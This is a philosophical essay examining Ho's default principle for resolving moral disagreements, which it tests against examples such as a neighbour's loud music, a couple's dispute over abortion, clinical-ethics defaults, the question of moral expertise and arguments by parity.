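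The derivation is weakest at step 5. Someone can think that A has to justify herself when her actions affect B without making any claim about what A must do when she is alone. A driver who has to give way at certain junctions when another car is coming doesn't have to give way on an empty road. Ho's opponent can agree that the woman on the island may sing all afternoon and still hold that she would owe an explanation to a companion who was trying to sleep. The argument works only if one treats the demand for a reason in a disagreement, in step 2, as the same demand that applies everywhere in step 5.

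Ho's explanation of the island makes the problem worse. He writes that A's actions need justifying only when they conflict with another party's interests. In the disputes he wants to settle, they often do, so by his own account A owes a justification. One would expect Ho to conclude that the burden falls on the person who acts.

He could reply that another person's objection should not be enough to create a burden of giving reasons. If it were, anyone could hold up anyone else's plans by objecting to them. The economist Amartya Sen made a similar complaint in 1976 about critics of his minimal principle of liberty. On their view, he protested, "everyone's right to do anything whatsoever is made conditional on non-opposition by others" (quoted in Gaus and Nichols, *Moral Learning in the Open Society*, 2017).

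This is a good reason to reject a general duty to answer objectors. A man who dislikes his neighbour's religion may want her to stop praying, but her prayers take nothing from him, and it seems right that he should have to explain himself and she should not. Ho's opponent can accept this and still say that A has to justify an action when it damages B's interests, for instance by depriving him of sleep or money, and not merely when B dislikes it. Ho defines an asymmetric disagreement by what each person wants, so his principle puts the same burden on the man who dislikes the prayers and on the companion who cannot sleep.

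Ho could also retreat to claiming only that B has to speak first. Lawyers distinguish the burden of producing some evidence from the burden of persuading the court. It is reasonable to ask B to point to something wrong with A's plan before A has to defend it, since she can't answer an objection with no content. This much may follow from the decision to settle disputes by reasons. But once B has said that he can't sleep, he has met that burden. The remaining question is who should win if the reasons are inconclusive, and the island example doesn't settle it, because nobody on the island has given a reason against anything.

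### The neighbour's music

Suppose Neil likes to play loud music at eleven at night, and Ruth, who lives next door, wants him to stop so she can sleep. Under the default principle, Ruth has to give Neil a compelling reason to stop, and if her reasons are inconclusive, he may carry on.

Ruth can describe the same evening differently. She wants to sleep in her own bed, and Neil is stopping her by filling her bedroom with noise. Now Ruth is the one who wants to do something and Neil is restricting her, so he has to supply the compelling reason.

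Neil might protest that he isn't trying to keep Ruth awake and would be delighted if she slept through his music. Ho's definition gives him some support, since it requires B to want A to refrain from something, and Neil doesn't want Ruth to refrain from anything. But Ruth could likewise say that she would be delighted if he enjoyed his music through headphones. Each wants something for themselves and finds the other in the way, which on Ho's definitions makes the disagreement symmetric and leaves neither with the burden. So Ruth takes on the burden if she says "I want you to stop" but not if she says "I want to sleep", and it is hard to believe that what Neil may do depends on her wording.

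The economist Ronald Coase observed in "The Problem of Social Cost" (1960) that when the law protects one party from harm, it can harm another. One of his examples was a confectioner whose machinery disturbed the doctor next door. Protecting either of them would harm the other, so Coase thought the question was which harm to prevent.

In everyday life we can usually tell who is restricting whom, because we have some idea of what each person is entitled to. If the building has quiet hours from ten, Neil is intruding on Ruth when he plays music after that. If she asks him to stop at three in the afternoon, she is asking for a favour. But the residents who set the quiet hours had to decide how much music is worth how much sleep, which is what Neil and Ruth disagree about. A default can't settle that question, so it can guide them in doubtful cases only after someone has answered it.

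The partner might also reverse the couple's dispute by saying that he wants to become a father and the woman is preventing him. Ho would then have to treat the disagreement as symmetric and compare their claims, much as Justice Blackmun did when he considered which spouse a pregnancy affects more directly.

A defender of the default principle has a better answer here than in the case of the music. She can say that the pregnancy is in the woman's body, and that each person decides what happens in their own body unless someone shows otherwise. This identifies A in a principled way that doesn't depend on how anybody phrases a wish. Many Kantians and utilitarians would accept this claim, for different reasons. But it is a moral claim, and someone could argue in good faith without believing it. And if the partner thinks the foetus has a right to life, he will say that an abortion imposes on somebody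 else's body, so the same claim puts the burden on the woman.

### The older presumption of liberty

Liberals defended a similar principle long before Ho. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill placed the burden of proof on those who argue for restricting liberty. More recently, this presumption of liberty has played a large part in public reason liberalism, whose supporters hold that the state may coerce people only on grounds that those people could reasonably accept. In *How not to argue for the presumption of liberty*, Brennan and Freiman (2024) name Gerald Gaus and John Rawls as liberals whose theories depend on it.

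A contributor to Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2018) points out that Thomas Hobbes valued peace above everything and thought it required absolute obedience to the law. People enjoyed liberty where the law was silent. The contributor asks why we should treat liberty, rather than peace, stability or justice, as the default.

Hobbes agreed with liberals that people may do what no law forbids, but he rejected their view that a ruler who forbids something owes his subjects a justification. The first claim does not imply the second, and Ho needs the second because he thinks that B has to justify stopping A. Hobbes also argued for his conclusions at great length, so he is very unlikely to have refused to settle questions by reasons.

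The best-known argument for the presumption comes from Stanley Benn's *A Theory of Freedom* (1988). In Benn's example, Alan is sitting on a public beach, splitting one pebble by hitting it with another. Betty asks him what he is doing. He may explain, but he doesn't have to, and if she demanded that he justify himself, he could fairly wonder what he was supposed to have done wrong. Then Betty handcuffs him, or takes away all the pebbles within his reach. Now Alan can demand a justification from her. She can't reply that he never justified splitting the pebbles, because doing so did not interfere with her. Benn concludes that only the person who interferes with someone else has to justify herself.

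Benn's story improves on the desert island by including two people, but the activity he chose does Betty no harm. If Alan's splinters were flying into her eyes, she could demand a justification.

Brennan and Freiman think the story shows very little. In their view, any moral concern trivially has a presumption in its favour if we specify that it is the only relevant one, and it is easy to construct examples for other concerns. Suppose Betty has a bottle of water she doesn't want and could effortlessly hand it to Alan, who is thirsty. If she pours it into the sand instead, he can ask her why. This shows only that Alan's thirst decides the case when nothing else matters, not that we must all help each other by default and justify anything we want to keep. Or suppose a father gives one of his two children a larger slice of cake. If we know nothing else about them, he seems to owe the other child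 an explanation, so one could argue in the same way for a presumption of equality.

The objection also applies to Ho, although he doesn't mention Benn. On the island, the woman's wishes are the only thing at stake because Ho has removed everybody else.

Gaus and Nichols discuss Rainer Forst and Stephen Macedo, who object that it is biased to treat liberty as a starting point that needs no justification. If claims of equality and justice must be justified but Alan's liberty need not be, then liberty has an advantage over those values that no argument supports.

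The best reply to Brennan and Freiman concedes part of their point. Welfare and equality are relevant only to some disputes, so anyone who appeals to them has to point to an injury or an unfair share, whereas A's liberty is relevant whenever someone tries to stop her. If B can point to nothing, A's liberty is the only concern in the case, without any philosopher having to stipulate that it is. This is enough to protect Alan's pebbles and the neighbour's prayers.

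It isn't enough for a dispute like the couple's. The partner has pointed to a commitment, and he and the woman disagree about how much it matters, so her liberty is one of several concerns, and Benn's story doesn't show how to weigh them. The reply also needs an explanation of why A's wish about her own conduct counts when B's wish about it does not, since every asymmetric disagreement involves both wishes.

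Most people would agree that each of us has a special say over our own actions. Jason Brennan once held this view, writing in a 2016 chapter on moral pluralism that everyday morality presumes people free to live as they see best, without asking permission or justifying themselves. The blogger DBx (2021) quotes the passage with approval in *quotation of the day 3558*. Eight years after the chapter, Brennan and Freiman called the presumption "supposed". Brennan may have changed his mind, or may think that the presumption needs better support than Benn gave it.

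The philosopher Kyle Swan observes that even authoritarians feel some pressure to argue that their restrictions promote virtue or protect important traditions. This supports Ho by suggesting that people with very different theories expect restrictions to have reasons behind them. But it treats the presumption as a moral belief that many people happen to share, while Ho claimed it was a rule that nobody who argues can reject. An authoritarian who offers a reason for a restriction also has not agreed to lift it if his opponents find the reason inconclusive.

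### How people fill the gaps in rules

Gaus and Nichols also tested experimentally whether people assume they are free to act when no rule covers the case. A learner who has been taught a few rules could assume that she may do whatever the rules don't forbid, which Gaus and Nichols call natural liberty, or that she may do only what the rules expressly allow, which they call residual prohibition.

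In two studies by Gaus and Nichols, with 114 and 49 participants, people who had learned prohibitions tended to infer natural liberty, while the answers of people who had learned permissions did not differ significantly from chance. In another study, Gaus and Nichols taught 93 people either prohibitions, permissions, or rules of both kinds. The permission group now gave very different answers from the prohibition group. The group that learned both kinds of rules also differed greatly from the permission group, but only slightly from the prohibition group. Gaus and Nichols take this as evidence of some tendency to treat liberty as the default.

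Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, found the same pattern in several more experiments, where people taught both kinds of rule again leaned towards liberty. They also found that people were less inclined to infer liberty when the action might do harm.

Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated one of these experiments and extended it. Participants read about a farm where older mice teach the younger ones the "Rules of Mice". The farm has a red, a blue, a yellow and a green barn, and the rule book contains only two rules. Of 80 adults, half read that mice are allowed to visit the red barn and the yellow barn, and half read that mice must not visit them. A further 40 adults read that mice must visit both. All of them then judged whether a mouse called Marky may visit the green barn, which neither rule mentions. They gave one rating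 from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible) and another from 1 (not forbidden) to 6 (forbidden). The average ratings were:

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Green barn permissible | Green barn forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Mice are allowed to visit them | 1.93 | 5.02 |
| Mice must not visit them | 5.74 | 1.52 |
| Mice must visit them | 4.02 | 2.68 |

Two short sentences moved people from one side of the scale to the other. The group who learned what mice must do leaned towards liberty, but only their rating of how forbidden the barn was differed significantly from the midpoint.

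Nichols and Gaus had predicted these results from how people learn from teachers. A learner assumes that a knowledgeable teacher chooses the most informative examples. If a swimming pool's sign prohibits diving and glass bottles, visitors assume that it lists everything the management wants to prevent, and conclude that they may wear goggles. If a ticket lists the pool and the sauna, they assume that it doesn't cover the gym. One participant reasoned that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that."

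Young children judge actions that rules don't mention somewhat differently from adults. *Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026), a study of 115 adults and 120 children aged four to six, found that until the age of five, children taught prohibitions remained restrictive about such actions. After that they reasoned more like adults. This makes it less likely that people start out with a presumption of liberty and have to learn exceptions to it.

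These findings are useful to anyone who writes rules. If a hospital lists what visitors must not do, visitors will probably assume that everything else is allowed, whatever the hospital intended. The findings also suggest that the presumption of liberty isn't peculiar to liberal philosophers, although the participants in the original studies were American adults, who don't represent everyone. Brennan and Freiman deny that the experiments show that the intuitions behind Benn's story are close to universal.

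These findings give the default principle only weak support. No other mouse objects to Marky's visit, so the participants never had to consider a disagreement. They also weren't asked whether the older mice owed Marky a reason for their rules. Hobbes and Mill could have given the same answers. The people who learned permissions also reasoned sensibly when they concluded that the green barn was out of bounds, so a competent user of rules need not accept a permissive default. And if possible harm weakens the inference to liberty, people will be least inclined to make it in the disputes that most need settling. Even if everyone leaned strongly towards liberty, that would only show what people assume, and they could be wrong.

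Besides reporting their experiments, Gaus and Nichols argue that natural liberty is the better system to have, though they accept that people can learn either one. An open society constantly meets situations that its rules did not foresee, and people who may try whatever isn't forbidden will explore those situations more effectively. This argument addresses Ullmann-Margalit's second question because it gives a reason for setting the default in one direction. But it relies on the value of discovery, and it is about whole systems of rules. Even open societies often reverse the default where trying something new can be deadly. For example, they require a company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, rather than waiting for someone to show that it is dangerous.

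### Defaults in clinical ethics

Ho designed his principle for hospitals, which already use many defaults. Not all of these defaults favour the person who wants to act. In *Default Positions in Clinical Ethics*, Crutchfield, Gibb and Redinger define a default position as an accepted pattern of practice that clinicians follow unless there are reasons against it. Whoever wants to depart from the default must give those reasons. Some defaults uphold respect for persons, such as the presumption that patients can make their own medical decisions. Others promote patients' welfare, such as the presumption that someone whose heart stops wants to be resuscitated. Others promote justice, such as the rule that an emergency room cannot turn a patient away.

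Several of these put the burden of giving reasons where Ho's principle would not. Someone who doesn't want a vaccine may have to prove, often in writing, that she qualifies for an exemption. If a patient who lacks the capacity to decide refuses an operation that would save his life or a limb, clinicians will generally operate unless there is good evidence, from an advance directive or a relative, that he would have refused when capable. In both cases the person who wants to be left alone has to give the reasons.

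Ho could say that earlier arguments settled these defaults. On this view, somebody has already given a compelling reason for vaccination, which is that infections spread, and the exemption procedure comes afterwards. That may be right for vaccines, but it is less convincing for organ donation, where some countries treat everyone as a donor unless they opt out and others require people to opt in. Crutchfield and colleagues note that two communities can adopt opposite defaults with equal confidence. People in both can give reasons for their policy.

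Crutchfield and colleagues also doubt that Ho's principle is neutral between values. They cite earlier work by Abram Brummett and Christopher Ostertag and suggest that anyone who uses the principle must already think autonomy is worth promoting. Their own account allows for defaults that promote other values, but it mainly describes what clinicians do, and a common practice can be a bad one. At their own institution, for example, the convention was that only psychiatrists assessed whether patients could make decisions, a default they consider poorly justified.

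Crutchfield and colleagues' most useful observation is that some defaults are harder to overturn than others. They explain the differences by the harm that each default guards against. Clinicians often need several independent assessments to take away a patient's authority over her own treatment, but much less to disqualify a relative who has been deciding for a patient. In places where people are not organ donors by default, a relative's word that the dead person wouldn't have objected is often enough to permit donation. Wrongly taking away a patient's right to decide would harm her badly, while wrongly removing an organ from someone who has died usually does them little harm.

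Ho could adopt this idea and ask for stronger reasons when a restriction would do more damage. This would explain why the partner should need a very strong reason, since he is asking the woman to go through pregnancy and birth against her will. But people who think that a foetus has the moral status of a child will say that a mistaken abortion does the greater harm, so by the same reasoning the woman needs the very strong reason.

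## What counts as a sufficient reason

Ho admits that he states the default principle without any criteria for what makes a reason compelling. He later proposes evaluating reasons through arguments by parity, but these work only between people who already share some moral beliefs, and the couple may not share the relevant one.

Under the default principle, the woman gets the same permission in three different situations. In the first, her partner says no and gives no reason. In the second, he says she promised to continue any pregnancy, but she shows him their messages from the time and he sees that she made no such promise. In the third, he says the foetus has full moral status, so killing it is as serious as killing a child. She understands this claim but doesn't believe it, and neither of them can prove whether it is true.

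A man can hardly complain if the woman goes ahead when he has offered no reason, or when his only reason has turned out to be false, but he can complain if he thinks he has pointed to a child's life. Ho would call this reason inconclusive, but the man finds it conclusive, and its only failing is that the woman doesn't accept it. Whether her rejection is enough to defeat it depends on the standard a reason has to meet.

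### Reasons that are true

By the most natural standard, a reason is sufficient if it is true and outweighs the reasons on the other side. The partner therefore has a very strong reason if the foetus has full moral status, whether or not the woman agrees. If the foetus lacks that status, his belief that it has it does not by itself give her a reason.

Even if a foetus is a person, that might not be a sufficient reason against abortion. In "A Defense of Abortion" (1971), Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a foetus is a person from conception, but argued that a right to life does not include a right to use someone else's body. So the partner would have to show both that the foetus is a person and that its claim outweighs the woman's.

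The couple can't use this standard to settle their dispute, because they disagree about the fact it depends on. Similarly, telling two people fighting over a will that the money belongs to the rightful heir wouldn't help, because they disagree about who the heir is.

The standard also shows that the default principle is ambiguous. Ho sometimes writes that people may do as they wish unless there is a compelling reason not to, and sometimes that the other side must give such a reason. Suppose a swimmer wants to dive off a pier, and a rock that nobody has noticed lies just below the surface. There is a compelling reason for her not to dive, but nobody can give it to her. Ho's principle makes more sense as a rule about reasons that people can give, since nobody can follow a rule that depends on facts nobody knows. But then he has to explain who must be able to recognise a reason before it counts.

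### Reasons the listener could accept

Perhaps the partner has to give the woman a reason that she could accept from her own commitments. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known account of such reasons in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He began with a simple model in which a person has a reason to do whatever will serve one of her desires.

Williams thought this model too simple and replaced the single desire with a person's "subjective motivational set", which also includes her loyalties, projects, emotional reactions and ways of evaluating things. He later said that a person has a reason to do something only if a sound deliberative route leads from her motivational set to doing it. She may need to correct a false belief or use her imagination to find the route, so she can have a reason that she hasn't noticed.

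Williams called these reasons internal. An external reason would apply to a person whatever her motivations were. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Williams, Bernard Arthur Owen (1929–2003)* (1998), Williams resisted Kant's view that knowing an action to be right is enough to give someone a reason to do it. Williams used the example of Owen Wingrave, a Henry James character whose family insists that he has a reason to join the army because his ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life. Williams thought the family might truly say many things about Owen, but not that he had a reason to enlist.

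On this standard, the verdict on the couple depends on what the woman already believes. If she believes that all human life is sacred but had never thought of an embryo as a human life, her partner could use her own belief to give her a reason to continue the pregnancy. If she believes that only creatures that can feel have moral status, he probably can't, because a month-old embryo cannot feel anything. Two women with identical pregnancies could then get opposite verdicts, which is odd if the disagreement is about the foetus.

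The standard would also be too easy on people who care about very little. A landlord who is indifferent to his tenants, and who fears neither the courts nor bad publicity, may have no internal reason to repair a dangerous boiler. Nobody would conclude that he may leave it as it is, including Williams, who thought we could call such a man selfish or brutal without claiming that he had a reason to change. Williams's account is about what a person has reason to do, not what other people may stop her from doing, which is the subject of the default principle. The tenants have an excellent reason to force the repair, even if the landlord has no reason to make it.

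Ho's nine-step derivation likewise requires only that B have a reason that justifies stopping A, not one that A could come to accept. The partner would be wise to look for a reason she could accept if he hopes to persuade her, but Ho would need a separate argument to show that he loses if he can't find one.

### Reasons that everyone can share

A stricter standard would admit only reasons that all parties can share. In a textbook that Shea quotes, the physician Bernard Lo writes that people should justify their moral positions with arguments that could convince someone from another culture or religion. Public reason liberals make a similar demand of the state. This standard suits Ho's project best, since he wants people to be able to settle disputes whatever ethical theories they hold.

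The partner's reason fails this test because many thoughtful people deny that a month-old embryo has full moral status. Many others affirm it, so the woman's denial fails the test too, but under the default principle she doesn't need a reason. If we combine the default principle with a demand for shared reasons, a seriously disputed moral claim can never justify a restriction. Ho needs something like this combination to reach his verdict when the partner appeals to the foetus's status. If the reason only had to be true, whether the woman may act would depend on a fact that neither of them can establish.

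But this combination can give terrible results. Imagine an abolitionist in 1840 who tells a slaveholder to free the people he has enslaved, because they are persons with the same rights as anyone else. The slaveholder denies this, and so do many of his educated neighbours. The abolitionist has not given a reason that they all share, so the slaveholder seems to be permitted to keep these people enslaved.

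Ho would surely answer that the enslaved people are parties to the dispute, and that the slaveholder has to give a reason because he is restricting them. This answer is right, but it requires first counting the enslaved people among those whose wishes matter, which the slaveholder refuses to do. Opponents of abortion think that Ho makes the same mistake about the foetus as the slaveholder makes about the people he enslaves.

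Enslaved people could and did demand their freedom, whereas an embryo doesn't want anything, which may be why many people who side with the abolitionist feel no pressure to side with the partner. But a newborn baby can't demand anything either, and anyone who makes the capacity to want things a condition of moral status has taken a side in the couple's dispute. We can use the default principle to decide how to treat the parties to a disagreement only once we know who they are, so people who disagree about who the parties are have to answer that question on other grounds.

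### Are values only preferences?

Ho sets the partner's conviction aside because he claims that differences of value typically come down to subjective preferences, which give no reason to restrict A. But "typically" allows exceptions, and the partner will say that his view of the foetus is one of them.

Ho's claim is also a metaethical position, which a moral realist would reject. The impasse doesn't show which of them is right. As *Controversial views and moral realism* points out, people have used persistent disagreement to argue that there are no moral facts, but one could equally say that people who keep arguing about medical ethics presuppose that there is a fact to get right. Neither inference is reliable, since people disagree both about matters of fact, such as the total of a restaurant bill, and about matters of taste, such as which comedian is funniest.

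Even if values are preferences, the partner may still have a reason to stop the woman. On a desire-based account, preferences are what give people reasons, and he badly wants the pregnancy to continue. We may think his wish doesn't justify interfering with her, but that is a moral judgment about which reasons justify interference. The value people place on being left alone would also be a preference, so Ho can't dismiss the partner's values as preferences and then rely on the woman's autonomy as though it were something more.

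He would do better to drop the claim. The default principle could state that A may act when the argument ends in deadlock, without explaining the deadlock. The partner could then accept that he has failed to show that the foetus has full moral status and still believe that it does. The partner would lose the dispute without having to agree that his deeply held conviction is a matter of taste.

### Foundations in physics, mathematics and law

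Ho thinks ethics can proceed without settled foundations because other disciplines do. Philosophers still disagree about whether physical theories describe an underlying reality or merely fit what we observe, whether numbers exist, and whether the law depends on morality. Physicists, mathematicians and lawyers continue their work anyway. *Is Moral Expertise Possible* reports his argument that anyone who rejects ethics because of unsettled questions in metaethics would also have to reject physics, mathematics and law.

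The comparison holds up well for physics. *Why We Can't Resolve the Scientific Realism Debate* (American Philosophical Association blog, 2023) argues that the realism debate has no bearing on whether we should trust advice based on science. Realists and antirealists make metaphysical claims that scientists can't investigate, such as whether reality is ultimately material or ideal. A patient can trust the results of a vaccine trial without having a view on that.

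Law is a harder case. Anti-positivists think that moral facts help determine what the law is. Many legal philosophers believe this would imply that some rules with all the hallmarks of law are not law. A judge's theory of law could then affect which rules she had to apply. Atiq, in *There Are No Easy Counterexamples to Legal Anti-Positivism*, traces this belief to an overly narrow view of which moral facts matter. If he is right, Ho's comparison with law is safer than it looks, but showing this takes a substantial philosophical argument.

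Abram Brummett and Christopher Ostertag accept that every discipline has unsettled foundations, but argue that these matter more in ethics than in physics or mathematics. People can do physics without knowing about the realism debate, and learn algebra without any opinion about what numbers are. But whether someone thinks abortion is wrong often depends on whether she believes in moral truths that God established. Brummett and Ostertag appeal to John Stuart Mill, who observed in *Utilitarianism* that disagreement about the first principles of mathematics hardly affects our trust in its conclusions. Mill expected the opposite in morality, because rules of action take their character from the end they serve.

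*Is Moral Expertise Possible* also uses Mill's remark, and compares knowledge to a tree in which scientists disagree about the leaves and ethicists about the roots. Two biologists can argue over whether species evolve gradually or in bursts, but only because they agree about a great deal of other evidence. Brummett and Ostertag conclude that Ho's method succeeds when people already share their metaphysics, but not otherwise. They support this with a counterexample about eating dogs, aimed at arguments by parity. They also claim that the default principle is a metaethical assumption, and that Ho has therefore presupposed a metaethics rather than avoided one.

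Cross-cultural disputes offer them some support. In *Uncovering Metaethical Assumptions in Bioethical Discourse Across Cultures*, Specker Sullivan examines discussions of informed consent in East Asia and argues that hidden metaethical commitments are a major reason such disagreements become entrenched.

### What Ho can answer

Ho can reply that most of what divides people over abortion isn't metaethics. Two people may both believe that God establishes moral truths and still disagree about when a human being acquires full moral status. A person can also oppose abortion without believing in God. In "Why Abortion Is Immoral" (1989), for example, Don Marquis argued that killing a foetus is wrong because it deprives the foetus of a future like ours. Mill's remark concerns the end that our actions should serve, which is a question for an ethical theory, not for metaethics.

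Brummett and Ostertag are right that beliefs about abortion run deep, but many moral disputes don't involve such deep beliefs. According to Harvard Medical School's *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, ethicists agree in most decisions about which options are ethically appropriate. For instance, they agree that a patient who has the capacity to decide may make a bad decision, and that a surrogate should express what the patient would want. Many of the cases that trouble them depend on uncertain facts, such as whether someone is in pain or whether an old advance directive still reflects the patient's wishes.

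Ethicists could agree this much because they share norms that are more specific than a moral theory. This explanation is simpler than supposing that they share a theory, which some philosophers think such agreement requires. DeGrazia finds that the most powerful ethical arguments usually start from a sturdy norm of this kind and rarely mention a theory. Ethicists' agreement may be partly due to their common training, so it doesn't show that everyone agrees. But it counts against the idea that ethicists disagree fundamentally about almost everything.

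It seems mistaken to call the default principle a metaethical assumption, because it is about what people may do, not about the nature of moral claims. A realist could accept it as a true moral rule, and a non-cognitivist could accept it as an expression of an attitude she shares. Talk of moral expertise doesn't require much metaethics either. One needs to suppose only that moral claims can be mistaken and that some are sounder than others, as *Policy-Development and Deference to Moral Experts* points out, and most metaethical theories allow for moral truth in some sense.

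But if the default principle isn't metaethics, it must be a contestable moral rule. Ho himself calls it a "substantive rule" for adjudicating disagreements. Brummett and Ostertag may have mislabelled it, but they are right that Ho assumes something people can reject.

So Ho's most defensible position is the modest claim that people often share enough specific beliefs to settle a dispute without discussing its foundations. When one side's reason depends on a disputed foundation, as the partner's does, a couple who accept the default principle can use it to decide what to do in the meantime, but not to judge whether his reason is good.

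Brummett and Ostertag reject Ho's comparison, but they make nearly the same one themselves. They argue that critics apply a double standard to clinical ethics, since even biology and physics rest on unproved assumptions, including the moral assumption that we ought to care about truth.

### What an ethics consultant could be an expert in

Ho argues that an ethics consultant can know something the partner doesn't, even if no one can prove a claim like his. For Ho, ethical expertise, in one sense, is the knowledge and ability to use the default principle and arguments by parity. An expert in this sense knows who has to give reasons and how to test them, though she doesn't know whether the foetus has full moral status.

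Almassi (2019), in *Skepticism and Pluralism on Ethics Expertise*, distinguishes doubt that ethics expertise exists from doubt that we could tell who has it, and from the view that we shouldn't treat anyone as having it. Ho mainly addresses the first doubt. A hospital could accept that people can be skilled at moral argument and still not know whom to hire or how much authority to give them.

Sceptics often contrast ethicists with scientists. McClimans and Slowther (2016), in *Moral expertise in the clinic*, discuss Bernward Gesang, who thinks that ethicists are experts only in a weak sense. He argues that a physicist can tell a student "You're wrong", but an ethicist can't say that to her committee. Christopher Cowley denies that ethicists are experts at all. He points out that scientists usually agree on what kind of experiment would test a hypothesis, whereas it is hard to imagine what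 experience could decide the debate over abortion.

McClimans and Slowther reply that doctors and scientists rely on values and judgment too. Faced with the same symptoms, some doctors prescribe antibiotics and others are reluctant to. Even with evidence from a randomised trial, a doctor has to judge whether her patient resembles the people in the trial. McClimans and Slowther conclude that experts can disagree and still be experts, so long as they make their values explicit.

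That may prove too much. Palm readers also disagree, as *Is Moral Expertise Possible* notes, and nobody takes this as a sign of expertise. Doctors who disagree about antibiotics can at least find out which patients recovered, but two ethicists who disagree about the foetus have no comparable way to find out which of them is right.

Rasmussen tries to avoid this difficulty by saying that consultants are skilled at balancing moral considerations against others and help people decide better. For instance, they can make sure that nobody ignores medical evidence or cultural differences. Brummett and Ostertag ask what "better" means. They imagine a woman pregnant through rape. A traditional Catholic ethicist might defend continuing the pregnancy, while a secular ethicist might defend ending it, and both could have asked all the right questions. Rasmussen's account explains why an ill-informed decision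 is worse than a well-informed one, but not how to choose between two well-informed ones.

Iltis and Sheehan accept this limit. They reserve the term "ethics expert" for someone who knows better than other people what ought to be done, and argue that consultants can't claim the title without an account of how to judge such knowledge. They think consultants have other things to offer and should say precisely what those are. Their view is more candid, though Brummett and Ostertag complain that it leaves nobody in a position to call a proposed treatment unethical.

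In practice, consultants do call treatments unethical, and Shea asks what they mean. They mostly rely on professional consensus, which he calls Conventional Ethics. Under the guidelines of the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities, for example, the "ethicality" of a consultation depends on whether its outcome fits established ethical standards. Shea contrasts Conventional Ethics with Real Ethics, the attempt to find out what is morally right.

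One norm Shea lists allows doctors to perform an elective abortion early in pregnancy for a patient who has made an informed request. A consultant who relied on this norm could give the couple a clear answer. But the partner wanted to know whether the abortion would be wrong, and he would learn only that the profession accepts it. This is one reason Shea thinks Conventional Ethics fails the people it should help. Conventional Ethics also replaces reasons that everyone can share with reasons shared within a profession to which the partner doesn't belong.

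Frush and Curlin (2026), in *Who am I to Say?*, want consultants to offer their own moral advice. They draw on the sociologist John Evans, who describes how bioethicists defended their authority in a divided society by keeping their personal values out of their recommendations. Frush and Curlin object that consultants who only help people choose for themselves can no longer distinguish a free decision from a good one. They propose that consultants, like doctors, should give directive counsel aimed at the patient's health, while leaving the patient free to refuse. Following Leon Kass, they define health as "the well-working of the organism as a whole".

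Frush and Curlin acknowledge that some people think medicine should aim instead at relieving suffering or satisfying patients' preferences, and that theorists disagree about what health is. They think doctors can manage without resolving that dispute, because people generally recognise whether a body is working. This is plausible for pneumonia or a heart attack, but it is less helpful to the couple, because a consultant who aims at the patient's health still has to decide whether the foetus is also her patient.

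Ho has no reason to object to directive counsel as such. A consultant who tells the woman that it would be wrong to end the pregnancy hasn't stopped her from doing anything, so the default principle doesn't require a compelling reason for the advice. Brummett and Ostertag also want consultants to have authority to enforce ethical limits. A consultant who used that authority to block the abortion would need a sufficient reason, as the partner does, and would have to defend the same claim about the foetus.

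## Arguing from like cases

The couple still need a way to judge whether the partner's reason is good enough. Ho suggests looking for a similar case on which they already agree. An argument by parity starts from a case that both sides judge the same way, claims that the disputed case doesn't differ in any way that matters, and concludes that it deserves the same verdict. Neither side has to name an ethical theory, but they do have to agree about the first case.

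Ho's main example was the dispute over same-sex marriage. He published it in April 2015, two months before the U.S. Supreme Court recognised a right to same-sex marriage. Opponents commonly argued that the purpose of marriage is procreation, and that same-sex couples cannot procreate without outside help. But the same opponents thought that infertile heterosexual couples could marry, so the inability to procreate can't be what disqualifies same-sex couples.

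An opponent might reply that the state can't tell which couples are infertile and shouldn't ask. Judge Richard Posner answered this in *Baskin v. Bogan* (2014) by pointing out that Indiana allowed first cousins to marry only if both were at least 65, presumably because they would no longer have children. So Indiana let elderly cousins marry because they couldn't procreate, yet gave the same reason for turning gay couples away.

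In another example, from Ho's 2016 article, a vegetarian argues with a man who eats pork but thinks it would be wrong to eat a dog. She points out that dogs don't differ from pigs in any morally important way, and concludes that he should not eat pigs either.

### From the default principle to parity

Ho derives these arguments from the default principle, which forbids people to restrict each other without a compelling reason. He doesn't want them to rest on a mere liking for consistency. Suppose X and Y don't differ in any relevant way. Then any reason good enough to prohibit X would also be good enough to prohibit Y. Someone who prohibits X but not Y must therefore be prohibiting X without a reason, which the default principle rules out. Ho concludes that anyone who rejects a sound argument by parity also rejects the default principle.

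The default principle doesn't explain what is wrong with applying a good reason selectively. Suppose a police officer sees two drivers speeding and stops only one of them. If she chose him because of his race, she treated him unfairly, even though his speed was a good reason to stop him. To say what she did wrong, we need a rule about treating people alike.

Ho can repair the argument by limiting it to people who sincerely believe that Y should be allowed. They can't claim a compelling reason against X, because the same reason would count against Y. This covers most opponents of same-sex marriage, who thought that infertile couples had every right to marry and weren't just overlooking an offence.

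But a person shown to be inconsistent in this way can also stop allowing Y. Ho mentions that some American counties stopped issuing marriage licences altogether because they didn't want to issue them to gay couples. The counties were consistent, since an argument by parity requires only that people treat both cases alike, and they can do that by forbidding both.

Ho could have used the default principle a second time to break the tie in favour of permission, although he doesn't. A county that turns everyone away needs a compelling reason to refuse a man and a woman, and its objection to gay couples isn't a reason to refuse anybody else. If the county has no other reason, it should serve both kinds of couple.

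The same tie-breaker works against the vegetarian, however, if the man accepts her comparison and decides that he may eat dogs as well as pigs. She wants him to eat neither, so she has to give him a compelling reason, and he has just abandoned the belief about dogs that she was relying on. She could say that he is the one imposing on the pig, but the default principle can't settle whether a pig counts as a party to the dispute, just as it couldn't for the foetus.

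### Eating dogs

Brummett and Ostertag object that some people would accept the comparison between dogs and pigs but draw the opposite conclusion. They write that Micronesians have developed a taste for dog and, if told that dogs are morally equivalent to pigs, will take this as a reason to eat dogs.

A Micronesian and an American could agree completely about what dogs are and how much they feel, and disagree only about whether it is wrong to eat them. They lack the shared moral belief that the argument depends on, so Brummett and Ostertag seem to be wrong to blame a difference in metaphysics.

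The vegetarian's argument depends on the fact that these three claims can't all be true:

1. It is wrong to eat dogs.
2. Dogs and pigs don't differ in any way that affects whether we may eat them.
3. It is permissible to eat pigs.

Rejecting any one of the three claims removes the contradiction. The vegetarian wants the man to reject the claim about pigs, and the Micronesian never accepted the claim about dogs. Many people who eat pork would probably say the animals differ because dogs are our companions. The vegetarian can then ask whether they would eat a stray dog, which is nobody's companion, or somebody's pet pig.

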